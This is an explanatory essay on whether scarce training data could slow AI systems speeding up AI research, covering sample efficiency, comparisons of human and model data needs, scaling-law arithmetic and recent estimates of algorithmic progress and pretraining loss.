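# Does a shortage of data limit how fast AI can speed up AI research?

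## What would it mean for data to limit AI-driven research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code and preparing training data to choosing which experiments to run. The term is loose, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

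Automating AI research differs from automating other work, such as accounting, because it produces a better AI researcher, which can then do the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. When the loop runs without people, it is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

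In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster while the hardware stays the same. The improvements come from better network designs, training methods, data, and tools built around the model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for taking this possibility seriously. It weighs this feedback loop against diminishing returns, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

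Suppose, for illustration, that a company's AI researchers take a year to halve the computation needed to run a model as skilled as they are. The company can then run twice as many of them on the same chips. If the next halving takes one and a half times as much work, the doubled workforce finishes it in nine months, and progress speeds up. If it takes four times as much work, they need two years, and progress slows even though the AI researchers are still improving AI. Forethought judged from the historical record that AI software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which favours the first case.

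There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. According to company figures repeated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI company Anthropic's Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Readers cannot check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

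Whether a shortage of data could hold the loop back depends on what current models learn from.

### How a current model learns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in stages, and "data" means something different at each stage.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. The data is mostly text that people wrote for other purposes. Nobody has to label it, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel put the amount of pretraining data for leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Much of a model's knowledge of AI research also comes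 from this stage, through tutorials, forum answers and shared code about the methods now in use.

The next kind of data is expert demonstrations. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines one common form, instruction tuning, as training on many examples of tasks with correct responses. A unit of this data is a worked example, which may show every step or only the finished product. People are paid to make these examples. Patel reckons each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations (Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026)).

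In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from practice instead of worked examples. It attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the task, its tools and its automatic scoring together make up an RL environment. The model produces the rollouts itself, often hundreds or thousands for a single task, but people or other AI systems have to build the environments. Data can therefore be scarce at this stage, even though the model generates most of it, because the supply of good environments is limited.

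RL also requires the model to have some chance of success already. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, a thousand rollouts will contain about five successes, and training can build on those. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand rollouts will almost certainly all fail, and with plain pass-or-fail scoring, a nearly right attempt gets the same score as a hopeless one. Patel gives this as the reason RL has not removed the need for human demonstrations.

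After training, a model can still learn, in a limited sense, from whatever is in its input, which is called in-context learning. The input might include instructions, a codebase the model has never seen, or the log of a recent experiment. The model's weights do not change, so what it learned is lost with the context unless someone saves it in notes or uses it in further training. Lasting improvement from experience in use is called continual learning. Davidson thinks in-context learning is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though it has some large weaknesses.

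### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data. Compute efficiency is how much it gains from a given amount of computation. People often run the two together, since an improvement in either looks like a better algorithm from outside. Suppose three training methods each bring a model to the same passing score at diagnosing failed training runs:

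| Method | Worked examples needed | Computation needed | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,000 | 100 units | none |
| Method A | 1,000 | 25 units | fourfold in compute efficiency |
| Method B | 100 | 100 units | tenfold in sample efficiency |

Method B might reach the passing score by going over each example ten times as often. If the failures come from a technique invented last month, and only 100 worked examples exist anywhere, Method B still reaches that score. Method A costs less to run but falls short, however many chips the company owns.

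Method A would show up in most of the measurements behind forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's 2025 estimate that the efficiency of training and running language models doubles roughly every six months is based on computation. Forethought also cites a study of how much data systems need to learn Atari games, but treats this as a separate type of efficiency. Rapid gains in compute efficiency are therefore weak evidence that models can learn from fewer examples. Davidson defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, but writes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has risen.

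### Three kinds of shortage, and slow results

Davidson sorts data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown that he credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that a company has some of a certain kind of data, but not enough. For example, it might train its model on all its coding environments at a certain level of difficulty and find that the model would still improve with more of them.

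A shortage of quality means that the data demonstrates the right skill at too low a level. Suppose a lab's demonstrations of how to design a machine-learning experiment all come from able undergraduates. A model that imitates them will design experiments the way an able undergraduate does. Step-by-step demonstrations from leading researchers would teach the skill better. In Davidson's scheme, harder environments or a filter that removes the worst examples would also help.

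A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data altogether. Davidson's example from AI research is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Code is abundant, but records of people exercising good taste are much rarer. A published paper reports the experiment its authors ran, but seldom the ideas they dropped or why they dropped them. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, thinks most kinds of work have this problem, because the written record describes the work without recording anyone doing it. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

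The remedy depends on which of these a lab faces. A lab can fairly reliably buy more data. It can also buy better data as long as there are better experts to hire, but some specialities have few. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Building them requires experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many" top ones to hire. More copies of existing data don't fill a gap in coverage. Better sample efficiency can help a model learn a lot from a handful of examples, but it doesn't help where there are none.

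Slow feedback can also limit research, because the events that produce the data may take months even when the data is of the right kind and nobody is withholding it. A test can check a short program written by a model in seconds, but fully evaluating the model's proposed change to how its successor is trained may require a training run that lasts months. If each run takes three months and depends on the results of the last, a year yields four results. A thousand rollouts, which are routine for a coding exercise, would be infeasible for such a task.

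Adding more AI researchers does not shorten a training run. More chips would allow several runs at once, but a software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without a large supply of new chips. Forethought's 2025 report lists two major obstacles: long training runs, and fixed computing power, which limits the number of experiments. It suggests that better algorithms could get around both by making runs and experiments progressively faster. Small trials can also replace large ones if their results hold at full scale.

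### When a shortage could matter

The consequences of a data shortage depend on when it occurs, and Forethought's 2026 analysis distinguishes three moments. Davidson places the start of a software intelligence explosion at the point where a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

A shortage of data before parity would delay the start of AI-driven research, which Davidson finds plausible. Skills that models learn through RL still seem to transfer only to a limited extent to new tasks. If that continues, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research workflow, by recording researchers' screens or building environments for one research task after another.

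During the acceleration, a shortage would slow or weaken the loop. The company has a large advantage at this stage because the work it wants to improve happens in-house, so it can see where its AI systems do badly and make data to fix that. But those systems would be inventing techniques that no human has written about, and models have so far learned their skills largely from human writing.

When AI is later applied to other fields, a shortage of data would limit how far the gains spread. A system trained for AI research would have little data on how to do most other jobs, and firms might refuse to share some of the data it needs.

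These questions are separate. Someone can consistently believe that scarce data will delay the start by years but matter little afterward, or that it will barely affect AI research but slow everything else.

Davidson expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. Reed is mainly concerned with fields other than AI research, and argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people) in every field, because most of the necessary data will not exist until AI systems are at work in the wider economy. In June 2026 Patel stressed how much more data models need than people do, and left open whether such models could solve the remaining research problems. By November Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple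 of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, but still maintained in a reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result.

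## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day will have taken in about 210 million words by the age of 18. In the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rounds this to 200 million and compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens in a leading model's training data. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is at the top of the range these figures give. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The ratio exceeds 750,000 only when the training data exceeds 150 trillion tokens.

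Many companies keep their totals secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports pretraining its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI puts the largest datasets at tens of trillions of words. The human figure varies too. The psychologist Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a 20-year-old who grew up with little speech around them, and without the boost from reading, has met about 30 million words. For a keen reader of the same age the figure is about 400 million. The ratio of training tokens to words therefore depends heavily on who is being compared with what:

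| Words a person has met | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 32 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 330,000 | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| 200 million | 50,000 | 160,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million | 25,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 |

Counting every token as a whole word makes all of these ratios a little too high.

### Driving cars and operating robots

Patel finds a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even with 16 years of everyday physical experience added, the total is 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla used to train their self-driving systems.

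A rough calculation supports this for Tesla. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes much of Patel's case, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as many. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are only about 70 times the waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are an imperfect measure of training data, because a company might not train on all of them.

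The LessWrong essay attributes much of this gap to the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). Smaller models need more data to reach the same performance, so the driving comparison may overstate the gap for models that run in data centres.

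Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that size fully explains the gap. In a reply to the essay, he pointed out that no known general-purpose algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and playing games, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving experience. Two years would be a big improvement, but it is still far more than 20 hours.

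Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with robots. Comparing only the hours overstates people's advantage, since the operator has spent a lifetime using their own hands.

### What people start with

One explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome corresponds to one byte per base pair. The genome can't hold anything like a trained model, but it could hold a good way of learning, including what to pay attention to and what to find rewarding. Patel accepts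 this, and compares evolution's contribution to the settings and goals of a training run.

People also draw on what they have learned since birth. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar visual cues from a simple platform game. Players normally finished the game in under two minutes. With the main cues about objects masked, they needed more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. A program that learned a related game by seeking out novelty hardly slowed down when it lost most of the same cues, because it had never relied on them. Much of the human advantage in such games comes from already knowing that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous.

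A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it is fairer to compare how it learns a new skill with how an educated adult does. Patel argues that people still need far less data. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, while AI companies hire large numbers of experts for each skill they want to add. This suggests that models need more data than people, but it doesn't measure how much more. Companies buy examples because the examples earn back their cost, so the amount they buy doesn't show how few would have been enough.

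### What people see and hear

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after subtracting the overlap between them. By this count, a child has received about 2.4 quadrillion bits by age 12, or 15 times the information in a model's 40 trillion tokens of training text.

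Patel allows only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses by adulthood. The LessWrong essay's figure for sight alone would be 600 trillion tokens, at its rate of four bits per token. The disagreement is about how to count sight. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before. The essay allows for only part of that repetition, so its estimate is probably much too high as a measure of useful data, though nobody has a good figure for how much.

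Comparing blind and sighted people avoids the counting problem. Byrnes estimates that sight makes up more than 99% of sensory data, yet people blind from birth are just as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. The volume of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people intelligent. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. The deaf example is weaker, because signing is also language, and a deaf child among fluent signers may see plenty of it.

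But blind children still handle objects, move around and ask questions. Losing sight removes most of their sensory data but not their contact with the things that words refer to. Frank listed this contact, along with conversation in which the child takes part, among the likely reasons that children need so few words. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support. It trained language models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. Children may be getting meaning and world knowledge from something other than the words they hear.

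### How much one model covers

A leading model also learns more law, medicine and programming than any one person, in dozens of languages. If its training covers the equivalent of 1,000 separate educations, a number chosen only for illustration, the table's ratio of 160,000 falls to 160 per education. Models have also become better than people at the task they are trained on, predicting the next token. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that comparing the two on that measure is unfair because people would do far worse.

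Training a model on the same narrow material that a small child hears removes most of the difference in breadth. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months with small language models. The models used the older GPT-2 design and trained on up to 24 million words of English speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Frank used an exponent to describe how fast each learner gained from experience. An exponent of 1 means each further hour of speech is worth as much as the last, and one above 1 means later hours are worth more.

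The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3 in datasets covering English, Norwegian and Japanese, while the models' clustered around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Breadth can't explain this difference. But Frank's evidence is about early vocabulary and relies on parents' reports of which words their children said, so it doesn't show how today's largest models would compare with adults learning a new skill.

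### Would larger models close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain may be a very large model. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If a synapse does about the same job as a weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 20 times larger.

Patel's reply relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

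L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's held-out loss, its prediction error on text it did not train on. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows. The third shrinks only as the data grows, however many weights the model has.

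How much data would unlimited size save? Start with a compute-optimal model, one that splits a fixed amount of computation between size and data so as to make the loss as low as possible. Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so a model 1% larger must train on about 1% less data. Making it 1% larger shrinks the size term by about a% of itself, and cutting the data by 1% raises the data term by about b% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

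a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears. A smaller dataset, D₂, then gives the same loss when

B/D₂^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and rearranging gives the saving:

D/D₂ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that Hoffmann's team had stopped fitting the constants too early, and refitted them to data reconstructed from the original charts. With the new values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, the model needs about 7.1 times less data.

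Newer data gives similar results. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla law is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. An infinitely large model is the extreme case of the first. They corrected this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. The derivation above still works, because equal losses still require equal sums. Their fits, with and without the correction, give savings of about 3 to 14 times.

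Dividing DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens by 8.5 leaves about 3.8 trillion, which is still 19,000 times what a person meets by adulthood.

### What the formula leaves out

The saving is larger for small models trained on much more data than is compute-optimal. Companies often train models this way because small models are cheaper to run. With Besiroglu's constants, an infinitely large model would need about 180 times less data to match the loss of a model with 10 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. That is a much bigger saving than Patel's tenfold, but the infinitely large model would still need around 110 billion tokens, more than 500 times the human figure.

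Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that the law also describes a single pass through the data. When data is scarce, a model can go over it several times, though too many passes make it memorise the training text and predict new text worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to get the best possible result from 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel's 18-year-old has met. They pushed the weights towards smaller values up to 30 times harder than usual, which reduces memorising, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited computation, this approach would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to get the same result. Baron and colleagues got further gains on 100 million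 tokens by adjusting the training settings to the size of the run.

If Kim's fivefold gain held at much larger scales and multiplied the 180-fold saving above, the overtrained model would still need about 100 times as many tokens as a person. Nobody has shown that the two gains multiply.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to skill. Another reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay suggested that below some level of loss, models might suddenly become much better at learning new tasks from a few examples. The formula can't rule this out. It also doesn't apply to a different kind of learning algorithm, because its constants come from models trained in the current way. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and Frank's results with young children also suggest this. According to the LessWrong essay, known techniques could make up most of the difference by using more computation,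 while Byrnes expects that doing so will take a kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet.

### When the gap matters

Poor sample efficiency matters less when many people need the same skill, because the cost of training is spread over many uses. Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on examples and training for one task. If the model does the task 100 million times, that comes to 10 cents per use. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be unemployable, as Patel says, but a model can read them once and then work in billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which takes the other side of the dispute, also argues that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

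The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in a reply to Patel, calling the focus on sample efficiency a mistake. He compared it to spending a career fixing weaknesses instead of using strengths. Lambert thinks current methods will be transformative anyway, and that matching the brain might cost $100 trillion in research. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but said that comparing AI with people shows what is still missing.

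The same $10 million is harder to justify for a rarely needed skill. If only 100 people will ever need the skill, once each, the cost is $100,000 per use, and hiring a person is almost certainly cheaper. Some work also changes before anyone can collect the examples. Patel thinks this happens even in software engineering, where people regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

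AI research includes writing ordinary code, and companies can spread the cost of teaching models to do this over a huge number of uses. It also includes work on new training methods, which come with very little data to learn from. Forethought's Davidson expects AI systems to be weakest where data is this scarce, even once they match human researchers overall, because they learn slowly and make up for it by seeing far more examples.

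## Are AI systems learning more from each example, or getting better examples?

A leading model trains on tens of thousands of times as much text as a person encounters in a lifetime, so it matters how fast that ratio is shrinking. Forecasters often cite estimates of "algorithmic progress", which suggest that training a model to a given level of skill takes several times less computation each year. These are gains in compute efficiency, which can improve without any gain in sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example.

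Better data alone can help a model reach a given score sooner. Removing spam from the training text does this, for example, without changing how the model learns. Filtering also uses up data, since a filter that keeps a tenth of all pages needs ten pages to yield one. This works for subjects the web covers thousands of times, but it doesn't help with a training method that only five people have written about.

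Improvements to the learning method don't necessarily save data either. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using additional computation mostly to train larger models. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind then showed in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that following the newer advice, by training smaller models on more text, cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models. Under the Chinchilla scaling law from Hoffmann's team, a reduction of that size takes roughly four times as much data to reach the same loss, so it counts as algorithmic progress even though it makes sample efficiency worse.

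### Old recipes on new data

A September 2026 experiment separated the effects of better methods and better data by mixing old and new versions of each. For every year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe for building and training an open model, and one public collection of training text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 pair was OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection with much more sophisticated filtering. The researchers trained small models on combinations of these recipes and texts, such as the 2019 recipe on the 2025 text.

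Their budgets ran from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation). At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between size and data. They compared the models by OLMES score, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Prediction errors weren't comparable because each model had learned from different text.

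At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, the average yearly reduction was a factor of about 1.51 from data and 1.24 from recipes.

The two savings overlap a good deal when measured in computation. If they simply multiplied, making both changes would cut computation by a factor of about 44, but the researchers put the combined saving at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15. The overlap is smaller in test scores, where adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation.

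Newer collections were not always better. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. "Better data" here means better for this test, and different data would probably have done better on a test of programming.

The experiment was also tiny. Its largest budget was 10^19 FLOP, while Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run at that limit would be ten million times larger. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text. The researchers suspect that large models can absorb almost anything remotely useful, which would make filtering less valuable. Their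 results may also understate the benefit of better recipes, because much of the work on model design since 2019 has gone into keeping very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs. The researchers also lacked the resources to tune every training setting, and the scores are probably quite sensitive to some of them.

Most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the public web. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a limit, and the experiment did not test whether text written by models can extend that stock. Still, AI researchers could plausibly automate the choice of filter, since they can train a small model on each filtered version and compare the scores.

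### Estimates from past models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from records of models that companies have already trained. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen threefold a year. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gave that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The September experiment's 1.57 is near the bottom of this range.

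The interval is wide because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. With so few data points, some results are implausible. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 244 million times a year. Ho treats such results as outliers.

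The 2024 estimate also wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods and data at any one time. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower, a critique Ho calls potentially devastating. Ho's best guess in 2026 was still tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes training after pretraining, which the earlier estimate left out.

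Ho and colleagues tried to split the gain into needing less data and needing fewer weights, which comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. Most of the gain appeared to come from needing less data, but the intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Even a firm result would have been ambiguous, since a model can need less data because it learns more from each example or because the examples are better. Ho mentions the result as weak support for the explanation that the examples are better.

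### Gains that grow with scale

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the improvements responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and swapped out modern components to see how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7.

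The largest improvement was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the 2022 advice to use more data accounted for the factor of 3.7 mentioned earlier. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else they considered.

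Steven Byrnes, who disputed the LessWrong essay on driving, shows how this can mislead in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose that transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 100 times as efficient at 2025 budgets. A company that adopted transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones would seem to have found another tenfold improvement by 2025, without any new ideas. If much past progress came from training bigger models in this way, we couldn't assume that faster research on a fixed stock of chips would repeat it.

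The evidence for this depends on extending a curve a millionfold, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP, roughly the 2023 frontier in the paper's trend. One reader of Byrnes's post also doubted that Ho's method would confuse growth in scale with new ideas, because the records include models of many sizes from many years, but conceded that size and year rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything, since models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training computation. Better data could explain that improvement.

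### How much is left for better learning?

Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for better data as the explanation. Companies have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed text, much of it written by models, that targets the skills they want their models to have. They also buy examples from experts on a large scale, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A comparison of two open models supports the same explanation. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 trained on more text, and that text was much closer to the skills that companies test.

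Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also inflates the figures. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the computation to train. That is a more than thirtyfold gain if a researcher counts only the small model's training. But distillation needs a larger model that already has the skill, so it can't supply the first examples of a new skill.

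Byrnes tried to put numbers on the different sources of progress, using a project called nanochat. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of that 600-fold fall in cost:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
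| Engineering for particular chips and settings | 2.5 times |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit, as a check on whether the story was plausible. With these factors, data contributed more than learning algorithms, as in the September experiment, but by a smaller margin.

A commenter thought Byrnes was underrating algorithms. The commenter wrote that Gundlach's team had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40, and that one of these, a rule for adjusting weights called Muon, gave about a twofold improvement by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that Muon and several others were important but came after the period they had studied. Byrnes then raised the post's estimate of the improvement from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer, from 3–5 times to about 10 times.

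The commenter also cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the computation. It did so without training data written by paid experts and without being distilled from a larger model. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither explanation has been tested, but the example shows how easily better data can be mistaken for a better algorithm.

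This dispute is partly about what counts as better data and what counts as a better algorithm. Another reader pointed out that data for reinforcement learning was useless until someone invented a training method that could use it, and that when a program generates its own practice games, an algorithm produces the data. For a lab with only a few records of a new technique, the more practical question is whether an improvement still works when there are no more records to collect.

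### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a form of held-out loss that measures how well a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39, so lower is better.

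Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that OpenAI's newest model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

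In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw offered a simpler explanation for this than a breakthrough in learning. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, then used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. gw called this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR for leaving it out.

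Other evidence fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For part of that time, OpenAI was not trying to build a smarter base model. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* describes GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as attempts to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. If a backlog caused the sudden fall, progress should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. Progress had not clearly slowed by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model.

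Anthropic's data gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's backlog is the full explanation. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. 机器之心 reports a sharp drop for the unreleased model from November, which a backlog at OpenAI would not cause. But this is a single model, and Anthropic may have trained it with more computation.

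The bend in OpenAI's curve could also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter a per-token average. But that change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the bend by itself. Mowshowitz thinks an error is possible but unlikely.

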